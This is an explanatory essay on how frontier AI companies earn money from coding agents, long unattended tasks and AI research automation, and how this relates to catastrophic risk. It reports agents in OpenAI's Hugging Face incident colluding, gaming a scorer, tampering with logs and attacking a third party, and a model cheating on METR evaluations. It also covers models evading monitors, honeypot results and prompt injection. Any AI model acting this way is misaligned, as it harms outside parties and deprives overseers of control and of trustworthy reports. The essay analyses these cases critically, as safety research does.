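# Revenue from the AI capabilities that also create catastrophic risk

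## How one capability can be both a product and a danger

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, and charge people to use them. Most of what customers buy is harmless even in the wrong hands, such as a contract summary, a translated letter or a tidier spreadsheet. But some of it can do harm, since a model that can find security flaws in a bank's software can do so for the bank's engineers or for a thief. Skills and requests that can serve both kinds of purpose are called dual use. The worst outcomes these skills might contribute to are mass deaths, the collapse of vital systems, and people permanently losing control over AI. The chance of such outcomes is called catastrophic risk. It is also called tail risk, because the outcomes are unlikely and extreme.

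The claim that revenue and safety conflict is defensible in a narrow form. For certain capabilities, over a certain range of strength, an improvement that brings in more money also raises the chance of catastrophe, and the available ways of lowering that chance remove some of what customers were paying for. A broader claim would overstate the conflict, because nobody pays an AI company for danger and customers do pay for a good deal of safety. Each part of the narrow claim can also fail. Customers may be content with a weaker skill than the dangerous one, or a safeguard may stop attackers without affecting paying customers, in which case caution costs the company very little.

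Some safety work also makes an AI product easier to sell. Suppose an office worker lets an AI assistant read her email, and a stranger sends her a message with hidden text that tells the assistant to forward her files. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An assistant that ignores the hidden text is a better product, and her employer will choose it over one that follows the instructions. In a public summary of its voluntary commitments, Anthropic (2026) lists safeguards that are also selling points, such as audit logs and role-based permissions for business customers, and an accredited certificate for the way it manages AI.

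Other safety work costs money and brings in none, so a company may skimp on it, but doing it doesn't make the product less useful to customers. For example, a company might spend months studying whether its model behaves better when its inputs look like a test. An accountant who uses the model to match invoices gets the same results whatever the study finds.

Some safety measures mean selling less. Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*. A classifier, which is a separate AI system, reads requests or answers and flags those in a restricted area. In Anthropic's own apps, an older, less capable model then answers the flagged request, which is called fallback. A student revising for a virology exam would have paid for the best model and got answers from an older one. Revenue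 and safety conflict only in cases like this, where the classifier blocks harmless work. The conflict shrinks as the classifier becomes more precise, and one that caught only weapons work would not affect the student.

### How models earn money

Companies sell frontier models in three main ways. Individuals pay a flat monthly subscription. Software developers pay by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word, for both what they send to the model and what it generates. Larger organisations sign enterprise contracts, which increasingly charge by use as well. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst puts the enterprise share at roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue and expects billing by use to replace subscriptions.

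Because customers are charged by the token, long tasks bring in much more revenue than short ones. A single question might use a thousand tokens. An agent is a model that acts over many steps through tools such as a code editor or a browser. To repair a program, it reads a dozen files, changes one, runs the tests, reads the error and tries again, often rereading its earlier work at each step. At the same price per token, the repair can easily bring in hundreds of times as much as the answered question. According to the Morningstar analyst, Anthropic's revenue grows this way, as more customers deploy more agents that complete more steps and use more tokens. Sellers can also charge more for hard tasks, since the buyer's alternative is to pay a skilled person.

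Revenue from long tasks is not all profit, because the company has to pay for the computing power behind every token. Under a flat subscription, heavy use raises the company's costs without raising its revenue. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations have already pulled back because of the cost. Newer models may also need fewer tokens for the same job, so the company has an incentive to sell more long and difficult tasks rather than to make each task longer.

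Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, counts more than 11,900 Anthropic customers who each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September. These customers supplied 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest.

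### Two routes to catastrophe

A capable model could contribute to a catastrophe if a person misuses it or if the model does something harmful that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards for a model with strong hacking skills, treats these as separate pathways that each need their own protection.

The risk from misuse depends on uplift, which is the extra ability to cause harm that a model gives a person beyond what search engines, textbooks and other sources already provide. The model may help an expert attacker work faster or give a novice a skill they never had. A company's obvious defences are to check who the customer is, refuse certain requests and ban accounts.

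Those defences do little to prevent harmful action by the model itself, because the customer may be honest. A model might break into a system to achieve its assigned goal, or it might have learned goals in training that its developers never intended. Researchers call a model misaligned when its goals or behaviour differ from what its developers and users want. OpenAI notes that this kind of harm can also arise inside the company, where models are used before they are released to customers.

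There is evidence for both routes, though the incidents were far smaller than a catastrophe. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors attackers had already used AI to find vulnerabilities and write malware in high-profile cyberattacks. OpenAI acknowledges a case of unrequested action, an incident involving the AI-hosting company Hugging Face in which agents taking a hacking test compromised a third party's systems.

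A model good enough at hacking to help a criminal may also be good enough to get past the monitoring that its own developer relies on. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives this as a reason for concern about hacking in particular, since a model that defeated those controls would make every other risk harder for the company to manage.

### Why the loss does not appear in the accounts

Suppose a company worth $500 billion sells a product that has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $10 billion a year. The owners can lose no more than the value of their shares, so their own expected loss is at most $0.5 billion a year. At least 95% of the expected loss falls on people who own no shares and may never have used the product. Economists call such a cost an externality. The figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the possible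 damage is much larger than the company's value.

Even the owners' half-billion is unlikely to show up as an expense. A company books revenue from a stronger model as it earns it, but American accounting rules have it book a future loss only once the loss is probable and the company can estimate it. Insurance would normally fill this gap by turning a remote loss into a yearly premium. But Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its share-sale filing that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, has the capacity to cover.

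A survey of 272 experts supports this picture of who carries the risk. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned the experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The experts rated AI users and the general public as most exposed, and AI developers and governing bodies as most responsible for acting, a result the researchers describe as misaligned incentives. The experts estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophic outcome within five years without new safeguards.

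That percentage deserves less weight than the finding about exposure. The survey counted $100 billion of financial loss as catastrophic, which a single severe hurricane can cause, and the panel put all 24 listed risks above 5% even with reasonable precautions. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as summaries of belief rather than measured frequencies.

Outsiders' losses do reach the company in other ways. A serious accident brings lawsuits and new regulation and drives away customers, and employees may refuse to work on something they think is reckless. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. This duty gives directors a lawful reason to turn down revenue but doesn't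 specify how much to turn down.

### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Companies have tried to make up for the missing price with safety frameworks, which are published policies on which capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the original idea as an if-then commitment, under which the company must introduce stricter protection if a model passes a certain level of dangerous skill, called the capability threshold.

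OpenAI bases its thresholds on "severe harm", which it defines as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three areas. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before release. A model reaches Critical when it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent, which calls for safeguards even during development. The definitions below are slightly simplified.

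| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without a person, given suitable equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Develops working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a person, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
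| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, shown either by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

Anthropic draws a similar line in biology and chemistry. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a safety report on those models, defines two levels of capability. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. A model has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the rare expertise that now limits work on new weapons, so that a well-funded team could do without one of a small number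 of world-leading specialists. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that "small number" means something like hundreds of people, that the team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs, and that the weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

The policy has further thresholds for automated research and for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and a separate compliance document covers hacking. The policy's bar for "catastrophic" is higher than OpenAI's for "severe". Its examples include threats to human existence and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems.

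The companies set these thresholds themselves and can change them. Anthropic (2026) reports that it revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 to fit the danger more closely. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was also revising its framework, though the company was still applying the Critical definition for cybersecurity in September. Because a company can change its own threshold, the threshold is a weaker substitute for a price than an insurer's bill would be, but it does at least commit the company publicly to a definition of danger before the next model arrives.

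### The danger list and the product list

OpenAI describes both a benefit and a danger for each of its three areas of AI capability. Biological skill can lead to cures, but it can also lower the barriers to weapons. Hacking skill can be used to protect vulnerable systems or to attack them at scale. Self-improvement could bring helpful abilities sooner while making AI harder to control.

Anthropic has products in the same areas. Claude for Life Sciences supports drug discovery and development. Claude Security scans customers' code for flaws and runs on Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Anthropic's model with looser restrictions in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 promotes the model's gains in life sciences and long unattended tasks, and also names biology and cybersecurity as high-risk, dual-use fields. The developer is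 itself a leading customer for AI research capabilities. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the company's share-sale filing as putting recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor, at the core of the business plan.

The capabilities that companies sell and those they track as dangerous do not match completely. OpenAI also studies nuclear and radiological threats, which have no evident mass market, and Anthropic sells help with payroll and unpaid invoices, which no framework treats as a catastrophic risk. Some of the overlap arises because companies look for danger in areas where models are already strong, and customer demand shapes which areas those are. Even within the same field, much of what a drug company asks may be far from weapons work, although Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to disguise a dangerous task as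 ordinary research.

Long unattended work is commercially valuable, but it fits the thresholds least well. OpenAI lists long-range autonomy only as a research category, without High and Critical levels of its own. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends partly on usage. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and commercial success is one way a system can meet that description. Anthropic had restricted an earlier model of similar strength to selected partners. When it put Fable 5 on general sale, the wider range of customers led it to add two possible routes to harm to its assessment: a misaligned model might undermine research at other AI developers, or decisions inside major governments. Anthropic still rated the overall risk as very low.

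## Agents that code and work for long periods without supervision

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it told customers that the model could work alone for longer than any earlier Claude model, and that its lead over the others grew as tasks became longer and more complex. Before the launch, the payments company Stripe had tried the model on a migration, a change that programmers have to make consistently throughout a body of code, in this case 50 million lines. Fable 5 finished it in a day, and Stripe said a whole team would have needed more than two months to do it by hand.

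Anthropic chose this example for its launch, and nobody did the two months of manual work for comparison. Migrations also suit agents unusually well, because the work is repetitive and automated tests can check much of it. But at current prices, a customer could still be interested even if Stripe's estimate is several times too high. At about ten tokens a line, reading all 50 million lines once costs roughly $5,000 at Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens. Five engineers at $15,000 a month each would cost $150,000 over two months.

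Anthropic's share-sale filing gives indirect evidence of how much revenue comes from coding and agents. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reported that business users on the Claude Enterprise plan who don't code each bring in less than $75 a month on average. A company would need more than 110 such users to join the $100,000-a-year customers who supply most of Anthropic's revenue. At Fable 5's launch price, $75 pays for 5 million input tokens and half a million output tokens, and a coding agent can use that many in one long session. So coding and agents very probably account for a much larger share of revenue than of users, though these figures don't show exactly how large.

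Tasks also cost 40% less with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, according to the filing. At that price, a customer has to run two-thirds more tasks for Anthropic to earn as much as before. Much of that growth has to come from work that nobody watches closely, because the customer's staff have no more hours than they used to.

### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of the tasks that agents can complete and expresses it as a "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs an agent six times on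 each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length:

log-odds of success = b × (log H − log t)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Suppose H is 16 hours and the odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length. The odds are then even at 16 hours, two to one at 8 hours and four to one, or 80%, at 4 hours, so the agent's 80% time horizon is 4 hours. The 80% horizon probably matters more than the 50% horizon to someone who wants to leave an agent alone overnight.

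The measure is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long an agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 16-hour task may take an agent an afternoon. The human times come from people new to the project, and a long-standing employee might be much faster. Success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and of the tasks near that length, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

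By mid-2026 the measure was becoming unreliable, partly because METR had too few long tasks to measure accurately above 16 hours. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it also detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. Sol exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies the task had ruled out, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

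| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. In November it published an update with a wider set of tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year.

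The trend seems more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn a 40-hour horizon into anything from 17 to 92 hours. Equal proportional increases in the horizon may also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

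A bigger doubt is whether the tasks resemble ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google have released about their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

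If Naam is right, companies can sell less unattended work today than METR's chart suggests, and the conflict with safety is smaller too. But the conflict doesn't necessarily shrink in proportion to the amount of work they can sell. Current agents are strongest at tasks where a program can check the result, and it is easy to check whether an agent has got into a locked system. The models are weaker at judgment, which an agent needs to decide whether it should try to get in.

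### Why unattended work is riskier

Suppose an engineer gives an agent a migration in the evening and goes home. The agent takes several thousand actions overnight, and in the morning she reads its summary and a sample of the changes. With a tool that suggests one line of code at a time, she would read every line before accepting it. Most of what she pays the agent's developer for is not having to check each action, but this also gives her many fewer chances to stop a bad one before it takes effect.

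She also has to decide in advance what the agent may access, because she may be asleep when it needs a password. She doesn't know exactly what the job will require, so she gives the agent more access than it may need, including the whole codebase, the test servers and perhaps the internet. A mistake or bad decision by the agent can then affect all of these.

Small errors matter more when an agent works for a long time. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being correct, the chance that a thousand steps are all correct is about 37%. Agents catch many of their own mistakes, for instance when a test fails. The errors they miss tend to be ones that no test covers, such as a wrong assumption about what the engineer wanted, and all their later work builds on those errors.

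An agent working overnight will get stuck at some point. If it reports an error and stops, the engineer finds an unfinished job in the morning, so customers prefer an agent that looks for another way. The other way is nearly always harmless, such as installing missing software. But a model that has learned to get around obstacles may treat a security restriction as one more obstacle. For example, it may finish the job by using someone else's password that it found in a file.

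The engineer's employer may be running hundreds of agents, and the developer may be running millions across all its customers. If an agent does something seriously wrong in one session out of 100,000, a million daily sessions will produce ten such events. Copies of one model also share its weaknesses, so a situation that causes one copy to go wrong is likely to affect others the same way. If the copies can communicate, one that finds a workaround can pass it on to the others.

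### The Hugging Face incident

Several of these conditions came together in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. The research model played the larger part. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had trained it to be "highly persistent and diligent in its work" and to collaborate with other agents. Forlini (2026) adds in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that some of the problems were so hard that ExploitGym's designers suspected they were impossible, and that OpenAI let some agents reason at far greater length than its commercial products allow.

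The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to exchange messages through an internal file-sharing system. OpenAI later asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to study what happened between 7 and 13 July. The two groups identified about 1,200 agents that had sent some 70,000 messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents could produce the answer to any problem without solving it. They then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept those answers, and tried to tamper with the logs of their own actions. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked, although nobody had asked them to attack a real company.

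Getting stuck seems to have been an important trigger. The hardest 22% of the problems made up 93% of those the agents discussed with one another. Many agents recognised that they were going beyond their assignment. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one that noted this and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent decided against deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's systems on ethical grounds, but kept using the access it had gained. A handful considered alerting OpenAI, but none did.

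The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the breach.

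OpenAI had instructed the agents to hack, given them problems that may have had no solution, and run them without the safeguards it applies to commercial products, so the incident can't be used to estimate how often a customer's agent would do something similar. OpenAI concluded from later tests that those safeguards would have prevented the attack. But OpenAI also sells Sol, and customers want persistence. The incident shows what that persistence can lead to when the safeguards are missing and the task can't be done honestly.

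### Incidents in ordinary use

Smaller incidents have occurred in everyday work. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, and METR believes most of the cases happened in real use. Anthropic's system cards are the source for 21 of them, including 13 that involved Claude Mythos Preview and 7 Claude Opus 4.7, and an OpenAI blog post is the source for the other 3. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. The totals mostly reflect how much each company has published, so they are a poor guide to whose agents behave worse.

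Even the companies are unsure what they should publish. OpenAI did not disclose one incident, which involved a wiki, until someone else reported it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it had considered the case similar to examples of misalignment it had already shared. The company acknowledged that AI developers have no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, particularly when it doesn't look like a conventional security breach.

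Rates from controlled tests are easier to compare, but risk can grow even when the rate is steady. Anthropic's automated assessment of Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, found a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving the user or cooperating with misuse, similar to that of the older Opus 4.8. But Mythos 5 is much more capable and can work for longer, so each lapse could do more damage. For risk to stay level as models become more capable, the rate of misbehaviour has to fall.

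### The cost of interrupting an agent

The most direct protection is to require the agent to get a person's approval before each action. If a long job involves 500 actions and a person takes 30 seconds to consider each, the approvals take more than four hours, and the customer has to supervise the agent throughout the job. Approval prompts may not provide much safety at that volume either, since someone who has already approved 400 requests is unlikely to read the next one carefully.

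Developers can instead use a second AI system to monitor the agent. If the monitor reviews only finished work, it never interrupts anyone, but it may report a breach days after the damage. A monitor that can stop the agent in time will sometimes stop it by mistake. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI chose a monitor that can stop the agent. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that the company had added more monitoring of agents because it had taken a week to learn of the Hugging Face attack.

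Astra's monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stops activity that may be unauthorised. OpenAI warned customers that its safeguards would occasionally slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the user may be able to review the action and let the agent continue. For customers who connect to the model through their own software, the task stops.

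False alarms are a particular problem for long tasks. Suppose a monitor wrongly stops one action in 10,000. A task of 100 actions has a 99% chance of finishing without a false alarm, but a task of 10,000 actions has only a 37% chance. If the alarm comes at two in the morning and the engineer gets in at nine, the task sits idle for seven hours. So a monitor that hardly affects short tasks can take away much of the value of long ones. These numbers are invented, and the actual loss depends on an error rate that isn't in OpenAI's warning.

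Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes a "significant compute cost" from monitoring every use of the model that involves tools, but gives no figure. The expense grows as agents do more work, because the monitor has more to read. OpenAI must either raise its prices or accept a lower profit on the work, a choice that a rival avoids by monitoring less.

Better design can make false alarms less disruptive. For an earlier model built for long tasks, OpenAI developed a monitor that pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if nothing is wrong. OpenAI tested it by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. This is encouraging, but it is easier to build a monitor for failures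 that have already happened than for new ones.

### Whether customers will reward agents that stay within bounds

Customers don't want agents that fake test results or break into other companies. If they choose better-behaved agents, developers have a commercial reason to fix these problems. An agent that keeps to its limits also needs fewer interruptions, which makes it more useful for unattended work. OpenAI says its goal is for future models to be so well aligned that the monitors never have to step in. That would remove most of the conflict described here, though developers would still have to pay to run the monitors.

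Recent results support this argument. OpenAI added "honeypots" to the hardest ExploitGym problems. These were simulated targets that tempted the model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. Without production safeguards, Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. In its launch post for Astra, OpenAI said that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, and told customers they could "delegate tasks with greater confidence". Another test started just after an automatic reviewer had refused one of the model's commands during an office task. The model could stop, look for a safer route, try a similar command again or exploit a weakness to bypass the reviewer. Astra never tried to get around the refusal.

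The improvement also appeared in more ordinary work. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own staff's Codex tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. It was also significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions or lose data. It's hard to know how much customers contributed to this improvement. Astra came out less than two months after a public embarrassment, and OpenAI says it strengthened its alignment training in response. But OpenAI also credits several long-running research projects, so the progress shouldn't be attributed entirely to the embarrassment.

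A model that scores zero could still fail on rare occasions. If it passes 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Over a million sessions, that would mean 3,000 failures. The real number should be much lower, because most sessions are far less tempting than a honeypot. But OpenAI built the honeypots after a failure it already knew about, and these tests can't show how Astra would behave in kinds of situations nobody has thought to test.

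Astra may also be flagged less partly because it is harder to monitor. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. The honeypot result is less affected by this problem, because an attempt on a target shows up in the model's actions as well as its writing. It would still be misleading if the model behaved well because it recognised the test, and METR had already seen Sol reason about its test environment.

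METR took some reassurance from how openly Sol misbehaved, because a company that catches overt cheating would probably catch worse tendencies too. METR wrote that it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. By this reasoning, Astra's better scores are good news only if the tests and monitors work as well on Astra as they did on Sol. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

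Customers can only reward the good behaviour they can observe. They will notice an agent that deletes their files, spends their money without permission or ignores their instructions, and will complain or switch to a rival. These complaints can help a developer find misalignment. OpenAI examined ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood had worsened and found them roughly twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. But if the user's mood worsened in one conversation in ten, and violations were twice as common in those conversations as in the rest, more than 80% of the conversations with violations would be ones in which the user's mood never worsened.

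In some cases the customer has no reason to be unhappy. An agent that uses a password it isn't supposed to have may finish the job sooner, and any harm may fall on another company. An agent that cheats on a software test gives the customer a passing result, and the fault may not appear until months later and may never be traced back to the agent. Persistence is also most attractive to the buyer in these cases, because a more cautious agent would have left the work unfinished.

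Severe failures are harder still for a market to deal with, because they may be so rare that no customer has ever seen one. A company that has run an agent for a year without trouble has good evidence about everyday mistakes but almost none about an event with a one-in-a-million chance per session. The blog thezvi argues that developers now expect their models to be misaligned and respond only when this causes a practical problem for a planned release. Customers pay for fixes to practical problems. Those fixes may also correct the deeper fault if everyday rule-breaking and the rare disaster have the same cause, as the Hugging Face incident gives some reason to think. But they may instead teach models to avoid only the misbehaviour that people notice. METR says an ordinary evaluation before release can't settle which is happening, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal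 systems, and customers choosing between agents don't have that access.

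## AI that does AI research

Many kinds of business buy coding agents, but the main buyer of AI research automation, in which AI does the work of developing better AI, is the company that made the model. Few other organisations train frontier models, and most of those that do are rivals. In June 2026, Anthropic restricted help with frontier model development in Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the company's estimate that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, which gives a rough idea of outside demand. If revenue were proportional to traffic, that share of Anthropic's $17 billion third-quarter revenue would be about $5 million.

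The developers' own use is much larger. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) put the median OpenAI researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. At that rate, 35 researchers would use $5 million worth of AI in a quarter.

A company recovers the cost of AI that does AI research through revenue from the later models it helps build. Suppose a new model is better at writing code and running experiments. The company's researchers use it to test more ideas, so the next model arrives sooner or is stronger. Customers switch from rivals to that next model, and the extra revenue pays for more chips, which can run larger experiments and more copies of the model. The company then starts work on the following model with a better research tool and more money than its competitors.

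How quickly this loop speeds up depends on whether research gets harder as it goes on. If the first model takes 12 months to develop and work on each later model goes 1.5 times as fast as work on the one before, five models take 31 months instead of 60. But if each model also needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, every model still takes 12 months. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

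Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the phrase "closing the loop" for a future stage at which agents can build and train models themselves, so that Claude continuously improves Claude. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the share-sale filing, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If that is right, a company could lose far more by holding back here than elsewhere, because giving up AI for its own research could put it behind in every product it sells, while ending sales of a dangerous skill loses only the customers who wanted that skill.

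### How much research AI already does

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The share passed 90% in September, according to the share-sale filing cited in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026). Code per engineer has risen even faster. Anthropic put it at 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 and more than 45 times in the third.

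Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Some of the extra code goes into work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic would probably never have spent four years of an engineer's time on this, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of its most important work.

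Even a huge increase in coding speed may have a modest effect on research as a whole. The relationship is known as Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If coding takes up half of a research project and becomes 45 times as fast, the whole project becomes only 1.96 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. Anthropic has found that people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company concluded in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

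Anthropic's staff gave a higher estimate of their own productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on the company's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic believes the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) found that a survey Anthropic used in its February risk report provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions, and partly because METR's earlier research had shown that people are poor at answering such questions.

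In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. This estimate comes closer to measuring research automation than counting lines of code does. But Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and they may miss mistakes that Claude makes as a researcher. A Claude model also rated whether coding sessions succeeded, and by its ratings, success on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%.

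Other tests have a more objective score. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, so the result doesn't mean Claude can make the training of a frontier model 52 times as fast.

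OpenAI's figures cover a wider range of everyday research. The company estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In METR's terms, this is a 50% time horizon of a little under three hours, far below the working week that METR found for GPT-6 Astra on tasks that a program can check. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Because researchers choose which tasks to hand over, the trend may understate the improvement if they now give agents harder work than they did in March, or overstate it if they have learned which tasks to keep for themselves.

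All these measurements cover the work that goes into research. METR looked for a change in the results, using pretraining loss data that OpenAI published in November. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

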